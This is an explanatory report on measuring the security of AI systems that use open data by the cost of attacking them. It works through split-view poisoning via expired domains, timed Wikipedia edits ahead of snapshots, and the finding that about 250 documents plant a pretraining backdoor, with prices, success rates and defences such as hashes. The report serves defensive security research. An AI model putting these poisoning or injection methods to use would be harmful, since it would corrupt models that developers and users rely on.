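# Attack cost as a security measure for AI systems that use open data

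## Open data as a route of attack, and cost as a measure of security

In AI security, open data is material that a system takes in and that people outside the developer's control can create or change, such as web pages, Wikipedia articles, forum comments, shared datasets and software packages. A model may learn from this material, look it up to answer a question, or read it during a task. In each case, a stranger who can edit the material has a way to influence the model without breaking into anyone's computers. Security tests usually report how often such an attack works. Attack cost instead measures what the attacker needs to reach a stated goal, in money, time, access rights, data items or attempts.

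### Three routes into a model

One route of attack is through training data. Developers of language models collect more text from the public web than anyone could read, including text added by visitors. Someone leaves a comment under a recipe, a crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) saves the page, and months later a new model may be trained on the comment. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) traces this path for comments on ordinary web pages. Putting the text on the page is called placement. The inclusion probability is the chance that one attempted placement ends up in the final training set. It can be low because crawling, text extraction and filtering each lose some material.

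In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers a question using documents it fetches when the question is asked, so new material can reach the model without retraining. Suppose a user asks a chatbot which campsites on a certain lake allow dogs, and the system retrieves a forum thread in which a stranger posted yesterday. The model reads the post along with the question. Exposure occurs when the system retrieves an attacker's material and passes it to the model, so a planted page that no search retrieves has no effect.

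Attackers reach agents through tool inputs. An agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out steps toward a goal. An agent told to book a restaurant table opens the restaurant's page, reads the customer reviews there, and fills in a form. The reviews are open data, like the forum post, but the agent can also act on what it reads, and it may have access to the user's calendar or card number.

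The usual names for the attacks come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Data poisoning means changing data so that a model behaves as the attacker wants. The taxonomy uses the term only for training data, but retrieval researchers also apply it to fetched documents. A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger might be a square of white pixels that makes an image classifier give the label the attacker picked.

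In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, hoping to change what it does. This doesn't involve training the model. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the attack is possible because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. They compare the attack to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text from a web form reaches a database as a command.

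Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which an attack reaches its goal under the test's assumptions, including a budget. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) gives an example from code security that does not involve open data. One model wrote probes meant to expose flaws in code, and a task counted as a success if a checker flagged at least one probe. With GPT-5.4 as the attacker, the rate was about 20% with one probe per task and about 40% with ten to twenty. Both rates are correct, but neither measures how much an attack costs.

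### Schechter's cost to break

The proposal to measure security by the cost of defeating it comes from ordinary software. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, began with the problem that vendors of packaged software neglected security because customers could not see it. A vendor could list features such as strong encryption, but competitors soon copied them, and every vendor kept claiming to have the most secure product. Schechter suspected that this race made some software less safe, because engineers spent time adding poorly tested features instead of repairing old ones. Claiming security without measuring it was also risky, as when Oracle promoted its products as "unbreakable" and reports of new flaws followed.

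Schechter's alternative was the cost to break, the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a flaw in a system. Cryptographers already estimated the cost of an attack by assuming the cheapest equipment and the best known method. Nobody can calculate the cost to break a word processor or a web server, because it depends on flaws that nobody has found yet, so Schechter wanted to use a market to find it.

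A vendor would offer a standing reward for every new flaw in its product, repair each one, and wait until the reports stopped. Anyone able to find another flaw for less than the reward would profit by reporting it, so an unclaimed reward puts a lower bound on the cost to break the product. The price somebody pays for a working exploit puts an upper bound on that cost, because a criminal could have bought it for the same amount. Buying an exploit does not require the maker's consent, so a vendor could measure a rival's security as well as its own. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) gives a hypothetical case in which a firm offers $250 for flaws in its own program while an intermediary, acting for the firm, buys a flaw in the competing program for $100. The competitor then has to match the firm's offer or concede that its program is cheaper to break.

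Customers could use the figure to choose between products and to decide what to entrust to one. Schechter suggested that a system nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money, as long as the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Ozment's rule is stricter, requiring the unclaimed reward to cover the total value of everything the product protects across all customers and installations.

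Ozment liked the idea but found several problems with it. A vendor that advertises a $20,000 reward owes that sum for every new flaw, and complex programs often draw a burst of reports just after release. The repairs that follow may make a careful vendor look careless. A tester could also collect the reward and then sell the same flaw to criminals before it is repaired. Even an unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, since it also covers the tester's risk and the trouble of the transaction. Still, two firms were buying reports of flaws by 2005, according to Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues (2005) in *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy*.

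Schechter's method is harder to apply to open data than the idea of measuring security by the cost of an attack. The lower bound depends on paying for reported flaws, repairing them, and waiting until no more are reported. But a model that reads public web pages is working as its developers intended, so there may be no single flaw to repair. Researchers therefore tend to estimate the cost directly, by working out the steps an attacker would take and pricing or counting each one. Such an estimate is closer to Schechter's upper bound because it shows that an attack is possible at a certain cost, though someone may find a cheaper way.

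### The gain on the other side

A defender can judge whether a system costs enough to break only by comparing that cost with what an attacker would gain. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, by Schechter and Smith, mainly argues that a firm running shared software may still be at risk even if a new exploit would cost more than the firm's own data is worth, because a thief can profit from every organisation that runs the same program. A widely used AI model is in a similar position, because one weakness in it can affect the many applications that developers build on it.

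Not every attacker is after money. Schechter and Smith note that competitors and terrorists benefit from the damage itself. Greenstadt and colleagues list the attacker's time, effort and other resources as one of four factors in security risk, along with the number of potential attackers, their incentive and the risk they run. A low attack cost is therefore a reason to look at the other factors, but it does not show that anyone will find the attack worth the trouble.

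### Units that do not convert

Attack costs are easiest to compare in money. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, for example, estimated that controlling a small part of a large image dataset would cost $60 in expired domain names. Many studies of open data report something other than a price.

Access rights are often the main cost of an attack. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by what they can control or reach: part of the training data, the ability to send queries to a model, the outside resources the model reads, or its internal parameters. None of these has a list price. Any visitor may be able to comment on a site for free, while getting a moderator's powers there might take months of good behaviour, a bribe or a stolen password.

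How large a data poisoning attack seems depends on how the data is counted. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a result from Alexandra Souly and colleagues in three forms. To plant a simple backdoor that made models produce gibberish, the attacker needed 250 documents, which is about 420,000 tokens (word fragments), or 0.00016% of the largest training run. The percentage is so small partly because that run was large, at roughly 260 billion tokens by simple division. The number of documents needed stayed nearly constant across models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, so it describes the attacker's work better than the percentage does. Neither figure includes the cost of getting a document into the training set, and a more complex backdoor, or one in a much larger model, might need a different number of documents.

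Time has a longer history as a measure, and its problems are known. Yee (2001), in *Security Metrology and the Monty Hall Problem*, considered adding up the hours that a team of testers needs to discover a flaw, build an attack on it and run that attack. The total depends heavily on the team's skill and somewhat on luck. Publishing the result also lowers the total for the next team, which can skip most of the discovery, and anyone with a finished tool only has to run it. The same must hold for published attacks on AI systems, so a cost estimate describes the first attacker better than later ones. Yee also doubted that one rating could serve every use, since availability matters most for a medical database and secrecy matters most for an intelligence database. For the same reason, a report of an attack's cost should always state the attacker's goal, because making a model produce nonsense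 and making it leak a password can have different costs.

Counting attack attempts in an experiment is easier than estimating what they would cost a real attacker. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) counts runs of the target system and calls to the attacker's own models separately, then converts some of these counts into time and money. One round of preparation took about 25 minutes on one benchmark and 7 on another, using two graphics cards. For the model that wrote the final attacks, the study used prices of $0.14 per million tokens read and $0.28 per million written. These prices don't cover the attacker's other models or the graphics cards. The study could not compare total cost with earlier methods because the records of those methods were not detailed enough.

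Certification laboratories get around the problem by rating attacks with points. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), evaluators score elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment. They score each factor once for working out an attack and once for carrying it out, then add up the points. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, uses much the same factors.

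The exchange rates are a matter of convention, however. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, compared the smartcard scale with the general method of the Common Criteria, an international certification scheme. The general method allows up to 19 points for time and 8 for expertise. The smartcard scale for working out an attack allows up to 6 for time and 7 for expertise. A long effort can therefore score much higher than a team of experts under the general method, but slightly lower on the smartcard scale.

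### A general formula

Many attacks on open data have a common shape: some preparation, then a series of small placements of which only a few get through. Let F be the fixed cost of preparation, c the cost of one placement attempt, p the chance that an attempt gets through, and n the number of items the attacker needs in place. Then

expected cost = F + c × n / p

The formula divides n by p because p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. If one attempt in fifty gets through, the attacker needs fifty attempts on average for each item, or 50n for n items. Graf and colleagues use n / p to calculate how many web pages an attacker would have to try. The formula then uses F and c to convert that number into a cost.

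Suppose an attacker wants to get 50 posts into a training set. Preparing the accounts and the text costs $200, each attempt costs 10 cents, and one attempt in fifty ends up in the data. The attacker needs 2,500 attempts on average, which cost $250, so the expected total is $450. If a stricter filter lets through only one attempt in a hundred, the average number of attempts doubles to 5,000, but the expected total rises only to $700 because the preparation still costs $200.

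The calculation works only if c and p refer to the same kind of attempt. An attacker who loads a page, finds no comment form and moves on has spent less than one who posts a comment. If such pages count as failures in p, c must be the average cost over both cases.

The example also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. Even then, an attacker who stops at 2,500 attempts will end up with fewer than 50 posts a little under half the time. Being about 95% sure of 50 takes some 3,100 attempts and $510. Real attempts often fail together, for instance when a moderator deletes everything that one account has posted, and a few hundred extra attempts from that account would not prevent a shortfall. The code-security test in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* also suggests that attempts tend to fail together. If every probe had had an independent 20% chance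 of success, at least one of ten probes would have succeeded on about nine tasks in ten. The measured rate was 40%, with ten to twenty probes per task.

A further assumption is that the attacker knows p. An attacker can query a retrieval system to see whether the planted page turns up, but usually cannot look inside a training set. In that case, the attacker may learn that p was one in five hundred only when the finished model shows no effect.

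The formula also omits any penalty for being caught, which can outweigh everything the formula includes. If each attempt in the example carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a $50,000 loss, the expected cost of an attempt would rise from 10 cents to $5.10.

Finally, n has to come from an experiment, and having n items in place does not guarantee the result the attacker wants. The remedy is to measure how often whole attacks succeed, from the first step through placement and exposure to the goal, and to divide the average spending per attack by that success rate. If campaigns like the invented one cost $450 on average and half of them reach their goal, the cost per success is $900.

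## The cost of controlling training data through expired domains and Wikipedia edits

Most early research on data poisoning ignored the cost of getting malicious data into a training set. Researchers assumed that an attacker could already change part of the set, then studied how much harm the change would do and how to detect it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined how an outsider could insert the data. They described two attacks that do not require guessing which parts of the web a developer will collect. In split-view poisoning, the attacker buys a domain name that a published dataset already points to. In frontrunning, the attacker edits a page shortly before somebody copies it. Split-view poisoning has a price in dollars, while frontrunning mostly requires good timing and the right to edit.

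### Datasets made of links

LAION-5B is a collection of five billion captioned images that would fill several hundred terabytes, so its makers publish a list that pairs each image's web address with its caption. Copyright and privacy are further reasons for dataset makers to publish links rather than images. Anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original websites. Someone who does so a year after the list was compiled may see different images from the ones its compilers saw, and split-view poisoning is named for this difference.

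Domain names are rented, and once the holder stops renewing one, anyone can register it and decide what every address under it returns. The new holder cannot alter the dataset's list of addresses or its captions, but can replace the old pictures with any others. An attacker does not need to know when a download will happen, because every later download collects the new pictures for as long as the attacker keeps renewing the domain.

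To find out how much of this space was for sale, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image datasets. They did so from data centres in two regions, in May and August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They called an expired domain "buyable" if at least one registrar, a company that sells domain names, offered it in August 2022. They left out names that resellers had bought, since buying from a reseller is often slow and expensive.

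The search for expired domains is quick. The team limited itself to 500 lookups a second, and at that rate one pass through the 5.6 million domains in LAION-400M, an earlier LAION dataset of about 400 million images, takes roughly three hours.

They then ranked the buyable domains by images hosted per dollar and worked down from the top. For example, a $10 domain with 5,000 images ranks above a $100 domain with 20,000. This ranking gives the cheapest way to control a given number of images, regardless of what the images show.

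### What a small budget buys

Carlini and colleagues calculated that, at July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for less than $60 a year. In the caption to their cost curve, they write slightly more cautiously that controlling 0.01% "often" costs $60 or less. For LAION-400M, that share is about 40,000 images. The calculation applies 2023 prices to the list of domains that were for sale in 2022, so the figure is an estimate of what such a purchase would cost.

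They also calculated how much of each dataset $1,000 would buy. Three of the datasets in their table came out after the first version of the paper. The last column of the table below is the buyable share multiplied by the size of the dataset. These image counts are rough because the shares are rounded lower bounds.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Approximate images for $1,000 |
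|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 610 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | 4,400 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 750,000 |
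| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | at least 0.02% | 250,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | at least 0.02% | 450,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 230,000 |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | at least 0.02% | 55,000 |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | at least 0.01% | 35,000 |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | at least 0.01% | 38,000 |

(A range of 0.02% to 0.79% also appears in the paper's text. It is left over from an earlier version and does not match the final table.)

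The price per image rises as the attacker buys more, because the domains with the lowest price per image are bought first. For LAION-400M, increasing the budget from $60 to $1,000, about seventeen times as much, buys roughly five times as many images. Only 0.71% of the images were on expired domains, and not all of those domains were for sale, so the $60 figure can't be scaled up to a price of $6,000 for 1% of the dataset.

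Whether FaceScrub or COYO-700M is cheaper to poison depends on whether the attack needs a percentage of the data or a number of items. Measured by percentage, the small face datasets can look like the easiest targets, and FaceScrub has the largest buyable share. But $1,000 buys only about 600 FaceScrub images, at more than $1.50 each, while the same amount buys about 750,000 images in COYO-700M, at well under a cent each.

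Older datasets generally contain more expired domains because the domains' owners have had more time to stop paying for them, but even a new dataset can contain some. COYO-700M was released on 30 August 2022, while the study was under way. On that day, the expired domains hosting about 0.1% of its images could have been bought for under $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting links, and some of the domains from early in that period had already expired.

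### Who was still downloading

An attacker who buys a domain in 2023 cannot affect a copy of the dataset that someone downloaded in 2021. So the cost of a domain matters only if people still download the dataset from its links, and it wasn't obvious that they did.

Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of the ten original datasets: the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random. Their server logged each image request and returned a "not found" error, which downloading tools skip.

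The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from ordinary web crawlers. The team counted an internet address as a genuine downloader only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images that the team controlled, including at least one from each of the six domains. At least half of its requests to those domains also had to be for images in the dataset. For CC-3M, a set of captioned images, these criteria reduced the count from 2,401 addresses to 64.

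By this count, LAION-400M had at least ten full downloads a month and LAION-1B-nolang had at least two. In total, an attacker who held the domains could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. The paper gives the monitoring period as twelve months in one place and six in another, so this total can't be reliably converted into a monthly rate.

The strict tests probably miss some downloaders. Someone who spreads a download over several internet addresses would fail the 90% test, and so would someone who downloads only part of a dataset, as is usual with the largest ones. Researchers rarely download all two billion images of LAION-2B-en, for example, but they do download smaller collections drawn from it, such as LAION-Aesthetics. About 77% of the traffic carried the signature of img2dataset, the program most people use to download such datasets.

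These logs are good evidence that the attack was possible, but nobody can tell from them whether a given download was used for a student's exercise, a company's product, or no trained model at all. In the general formula, p is close to 1 for any download made after the domains are purchased and without a check on the images. The attacker still doesn't know who will download the images, and spending more on domains doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

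### What 1,000 images did to a model

Controlling some images matters only if it changes a model trained on them, so Carlini and colleagues trained one on LAION-400M. They used OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, a model that learns from captioned images which pictures and words belong together. Such a model can label a photograph by picking the closest match from a list of possible labels. Carlini and Andreas Terzis had earlier poisoned models of this type, but with 3 million training images and an attacker who could also write the captions. Someone who buys expired domains has to use the captions already in the dataset.

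In one test, the researchers tried to make the model mislabel a particular picture. For the label "apple", for example, they found 1,000 captions that mentioned apples and belonged to images on domains that could be bought. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced all 1,000 images with one unrelated picture, so the model trained on that picture paired with captions about apples. They did this for ten labels, and the attack worked for six.

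The other test targeted the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The filter uses CLIP to measure how close an image is to a list of unsafe concepts and blocks it if the match is too strong. The researchers paired each of ten harmless pictures with 1,000 captions that LAION's index marked as unsafe, to make the filter block the pictures. They report a success rate above 90% in the main text and of 90% in an appendix, so at least nine of the ten attacks worked.

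Each attack used 0.00025% of the dataset. That is about a fortieth of what an attacker could control for $60, but the attacker needs images with the right captions, and the cheapest domains may not have them. For each test, the researchers used only domains that together cost at most $1,000. Dividing $1,000 by the number of successes gives at most about $170 per mislabelled picture and about $110 per wrongly blocked one. A single target might cost more than a tenth of the total, since the thousand images for one label may be scattered over many domains that also host images for the others.

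These costs per success assume that a developer downloads the list after the purchase, checks nothing and trains on everything, so they are not end-to-end figures. They also come from a single training run containing all twenty attacks, because training a separate model for each would have been too expensive. Each test had ten targets, so six successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between roughly 30% and 85%. The evidence that the attack can work is much stronger than the evidence for the 60% rate.

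The developer pays for the training, which took 32 passes over the data on 16 graphics processors in this experiment. This keeps the attack cheap, but the attacker cannot find out in advance whether 1,000 images are enough without training a comparable model, which would cost far more than the domains.

### Prices since 2023

Nobody appears to have published a newer measurement of these prices. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoored models, still explains the threat through a 2023 talk on expired domains by Will Pearce, one of Carlini's co-authors. The $60 figure dates from July 2023. The price could have fallen since then because more domains in the old datasets will have expired, or risen because resellers may have bought some of the best ones.

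Datasets made of links are still common. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes DataComp CommonPool, a follow-up to LAION-5B that also consists of image addresses rather than images. LAION (2024) also used links for Re-LAION-5B, a version of LAION-5B without known links to child abuse material. According to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*, that dataset includes a hash of each image file. Hashes are the main defence against split-view poisoning.

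### What hashes cost the defender

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes. Dataset maintainers can compute a hash for each image when they collect it and publish the hashes with the links. The downloading program then computes the hash of each image it receives and discards any that don't match the published hash.

Checking downloaded images against hashes does not change the price of an expired domain, but it prevents most of what an attacker could do with one. The buyer can still remove the domain's images from the training set but cannot replace them with new ones. To get a poisoned image past the check, the attacker must control the page before the maintainers compute the hash, which means guessing which pages they will collect.

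Websites often resize images, crop them, or save them in another format for ordinary reasons, and each of these changes breaks the hash match. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of CC-3M from 2018 and downloaded the same links again in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had a matching hash. A developer who enforced the check would have discarded the other 1.8 million. Nearly all of those changes were presumably harmless, since the team searched for real attacks and found none. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) raises the same problem for LAION-2B, where a site that re-encodes its images would drop out of the dataset.

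A perceptual hash is less strict because it stays the same when an image changes only slightly. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. Checking them avoids rejecting harmless images but doesn't give much protection, because an attacker can design a poisoned image to match a given hash.

A published hash also has no effect unless somebody checks it. FaceScrub and PubFig had hashes before the study, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to publish hashes of their images, and the researchers added an optional check to img2dataset. LAION also made its hashes optional. According to the researchers, many users would rather have an accurate model than a secure one.

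Another way to close the gap is to store the images. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset with its own image archive, kept partly because other people can change what a link leads to. The archive also protects the dataset from dead links, but hosting it costs money. Copyright is less of an obstacle than for LAION because the images are in the public domain.

Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper but objected that the attack works only where a standard protection is missing, and so exposes no basic flaw in an established defence. Carlini and colleagues replied that the protection was missing from every large dataset of the previous decade, and that three more datasets had been released without hashes since the paper's first version came out. They compared the problem to SQL injection, which is easy to prevent but still common.

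The reviewers are right that the low price comes from a missing check and not from anything peculiar to machine learning, but a developer who skips the check can still be attacked at that price. Split-view poisoning is closer to Schechter's ordinary software flaws than most attacks on open data are, because a repair exists. The repair hasn't spread because it discards data, which for CC-3M meant losing two thirds of the original dataset.

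### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Wikipedia is harder to control than an abandoned domain, because its editors remove vandalism quickly. About half of the reversions that Carlini and colleagues studied came within five minutes. If an attacker vandalised an article at a random moment, an editor would probably repair it before a developer copied it.

Wikipedia forbids bulk crawling and offers official snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, so developers usually use those instead of copying the live site. A snapshot preserves each article as it stood when the software copied it. If an editor removes a false sentence one minute later, the sentence stays in the snapshot. An attacker who can predict when the software will copy an article therefore needs to control the article only at that moment.

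In 2022 it was. The software began a snapshot of English Wikipedia on the 1st and the 20th of each month. Several workers ran in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in a fixed order, and the whole job took nearly a day. Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, published the start time, and the pace hardly changed from one snapshot to the next. An article copied six hours into the last snapshot would therefore come up about six hours into the next one:

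predicted copying time = start of this snapshot + (last copying time − start of last snapshot)

Wikimedia did not publish when each article was copied, so the researchers inferred it from the public record of edits. If a snapshot includes one edit but not the next, the article was copied between the two. They narrowed this interval by comparing neighbouring articles. Their estimates of past copying times were off by at most 27 minutes on average, and using them to predict the next snapshot usually added an error of up to half an hour. An attacker could therefore expect to predict an article's copying time to within about an hour.

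Whether an hour is close enough depends on how long a bad edit survives. The researchers considered it unethical to vandalise articles to find out, so they searched all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 for comments that editors typically leave when undoing a change, and measured the time between each reversion and the edit before it. About 35% of the reversions took more than 30 minutes, and about 32% took more than an hour. This method underestimates how long bad edits survive, because it ignores those that nobody ever noticed and understates the delay when the vandalism was older than the preceding edit.

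### How the 6.5% comes about

An edit can fail by coming too late, after the software has copied the article, or too early, so that an editor reverts it first. An attacker wants the moment that best balances the two risks. Carlini and colleagues shifted all the predicted times by the same amount, a, and calculated the share of edits that would get into the snapshot:

A(a) = average over all articles of (1 − R) × (1 − L)

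Here R is the chance that an editor reverts the edit before the copying, and L is 1 if the edit comes too late and 0 otherwise. Each edit counts toward the average as its chance of surviving, or as zero if it is late. The best value of a gave an average of 6.5% for English Wikipedia.

This figure is much lower than the 32% of bad edits that last over an hour, mainly because the calculation counts an edit only if it was certain to be copied. If the researchers know only that the software copied an article between 2:00 and 3:00, an edit at 2:10 counts as too late, even though the copying may have happened at 2:50. An edit at 1:40 is in time, but must survive until 3:00 to count. The calculation also allows only one attempt per article, although an attacker could restore the edit after each reversion.

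In other ways the estimate favours the attacker. Carlini and colleagues chose the best value of a with hindsight, though they thought a real attacker could find a good one from past snapshots. More importantly, they left out Wikipedia's limits on how fast one person can edit and its bans on accounts and internet addresses. To change 6.5% of English Wikipedia, an attacker would have to edit every article once within about a day, which the researchers did not expect anyone to manage.

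The 6.5% is more useful when read as the chance that one well-timed edit ends up in the snapshot. An attacker would then need about fifteen edits for each one that gets in, or some 1,540 for a hundred. Editing is free, but 1,540 bad edits in a day would attract attention, and a single ban could stop all the remaining ones. The main cost is therefore a supply of accounts that can still edit, which the study did not price. The limits and bans would matter much less to an attacker who needed only a handful of edits.

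The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found rates from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The rate was higher than in English for 22 of the 35. A smaller Wikipedia takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, so its copying times are easier to predict. Some very small ones, such as Slovak and Slovenian, had low rates, but this may be a product of the method. Where edits are rare, the researchers could only narrow the copying time to a long interval, which lowers the calculated rate.

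### How much of the training data this reaches

Carlini and colleagues described 6.5% as orders of magnitude more than earlier poisoning attacks had needed. That comparison holds for a dataset made entirely of Wikipedia text, such as WikiText. It nearly holds for BERT, a 2018 language model whose training text was more than three quarters Wikipedia. Multilingual BERT was trained on the 104 largest Wikipedias, which makes the higher rates in some languages more worrying.

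Wikipedia makes up a much smaller share of large modern datasets. Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent collection for training language models. Even an attacker who managed to poison the full 6.5% of Wikipedia would reach only about 0.004% of the documents in Dolma 3. This is below the 0.01% that Carlini and colleagues used as a typical requirement, although some attacks have worked with less. A developer who repeats Wikipedia articles during training because they are good text would raise the poisoned share.

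Wikimedia (2026) also stopped the mid-month snapshots in January 2026, so an attacker now gets about twelve chances a year instead of twenty-four. It began to publish a new series of exports as well. According to Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025), these are built from a stored table of page revisions, not by the system that the researchers timed. The older system still produces the widely used file of current articles, and in early 2026 Wikimedia had no plan to remove it. The 6.5% is an estimate for 2022 and may or may not hold for either kind of file today.

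### Making the attacker wait

Frontrunning works because the attacker needs to control an article only briefly. Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways to lengthen that period, one of which is to copy the articles in random order. The attacker could then no longer predict when an article would be copied, and would have to keep the bad edit in place for much of the day. The researchers estimated that editors took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism. If an article could be copied at any time in 24 hours, editors would remove the bad edit before the copy was made in about 89.5% of cases.

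That leaves about 10.5% of edits getting through, more than the 6.5% estimated for the attack without any defence. Random order should still help, but the two figures rest on different assumptions, so we can't tell from them by how much. The 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate, while the 10.5% comes from a simple average. The calculation also assumes that the attacker doesn't use fresh accounts to restore the edit each time an editor removes it.

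The other proposal is to copy the articles and then delay releasing the snapshot while editors undo bad edits. The software would apply corrections only from trusted editors during this time, since otherwise an attacker could use the delay to delete good text. In the researchers' data, editors had undone 50% of the bad edits after five minutes and 90% after a day. A one-day wait would therefore reduce the share of bad edits that survive from one half to one tenth, and an attacker would need five times as many edits to get the same number into the snapshot. Having a snapshot that is one day older seems a small loss compared with discarding two thirds of a dataset, though Wikimedia would also have to build and run the system.

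Wikimedia's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) describes new exports that come with SHA-256 hashes, which users can check to confirm that a file has arrived intact. These hashes would not reveal vandalism that the software had copied into the file, because they are computed from the vandalised version.

A delay also protects some articles better than others. An attacker can choose pages that few people watch, or a language with few moderators, where a bad edit may last longer than a day. Carlini and colleagues also worried about small changes, made over time, that look valid to a human reader but affect a model trained on them. Editors would have no reason to revert such changes, so waiting longer would not remove them.

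## The cost of getting posted text into a pretraining corpus

Developers use text from ordinary web pages for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. An attacker who buys an expired domain or times a Wikipedia edit is targeting a source they already know the developer will use. An attacker who relies on ordinary pages has to post text in many places and hope that some of it ends up in the training data. Different groups of researchers have measured how many poisoned documents an attack needs and how many attempts it takes to get each one in.

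### How many documents a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) bases its figure of 250 documents for a simple backdoor on 72 language models trained from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers generally trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest received more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text and ran each setting three times.

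The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, meaning how unpredictable the text was, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. At every model size, the increase passed 200 with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 documents were too few for the attack to succeed.

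A larger model trains on more clean text but also learns from fewer examples, and these two effects might have cancelled out. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. They got a similar result with a backdoor that made a half-trained model switch from English to German. Its success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model was trained on, even though their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%.

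The models in these experiments were well below the largest in scale. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, nearly eight times as many as the largest model in the study. Producing gibberish is also one of the easier behaviors to teach a model. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety training.

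Another gap is post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues leave open in their main text whether such backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they report in an appendix that their own pretraining backdoors did not. So 250 documents can corrupt a freshly pretrained model, but most people only use models that have had further training.

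The researchers also put the documents directly into the training data. Anthropic argues that getting material included was already the attacker's main difficulty, and that someone who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer. The researchers did not test whether one very long page works as well as 250 separate ones.

### Counts, percentages and the size of the corpus

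Earlier studies usually described an attack by the share of the training data it needed. Yiming Zhang and colleagues, for example, assumed in 2024 that an attacker controlled 0.1% of it. If an attack needs a share s of a corpus with D tokens, and each poisoned document has t tokens, the number of documents is

n = s × D / t

The documents in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. At that length, an attacker who needs 0.1% of the training tokens must supply about 7,100 documents for the study's smallest model, 155,000 for its largest, and 1.2 million for a corpus of 2 trillion tokens. If a fixed count is enough, the attacker needs 250 documents in all three cases.

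In the general cost formula, F + c × n / p, n grows with the corpus if an attack needs a fixed share of it, so developers get some protection just by training on more text. That protection disappears if the attack needs a fixed number of documents. Souly and colleagues also argue that attacks become easier as models grow, because a larger corpus gives an attacker more places to post. This is true if the developer gets the extra text by crawling more pages or filtering them less strictly, since either would raise p. Adding licensed books would make the corpus larger without helping someone who posts comments.

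The percentage of training text that is poisoned still matters for some attack goals. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how corrupt training text lowers a model's general quality without a trigger. They found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly follows C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

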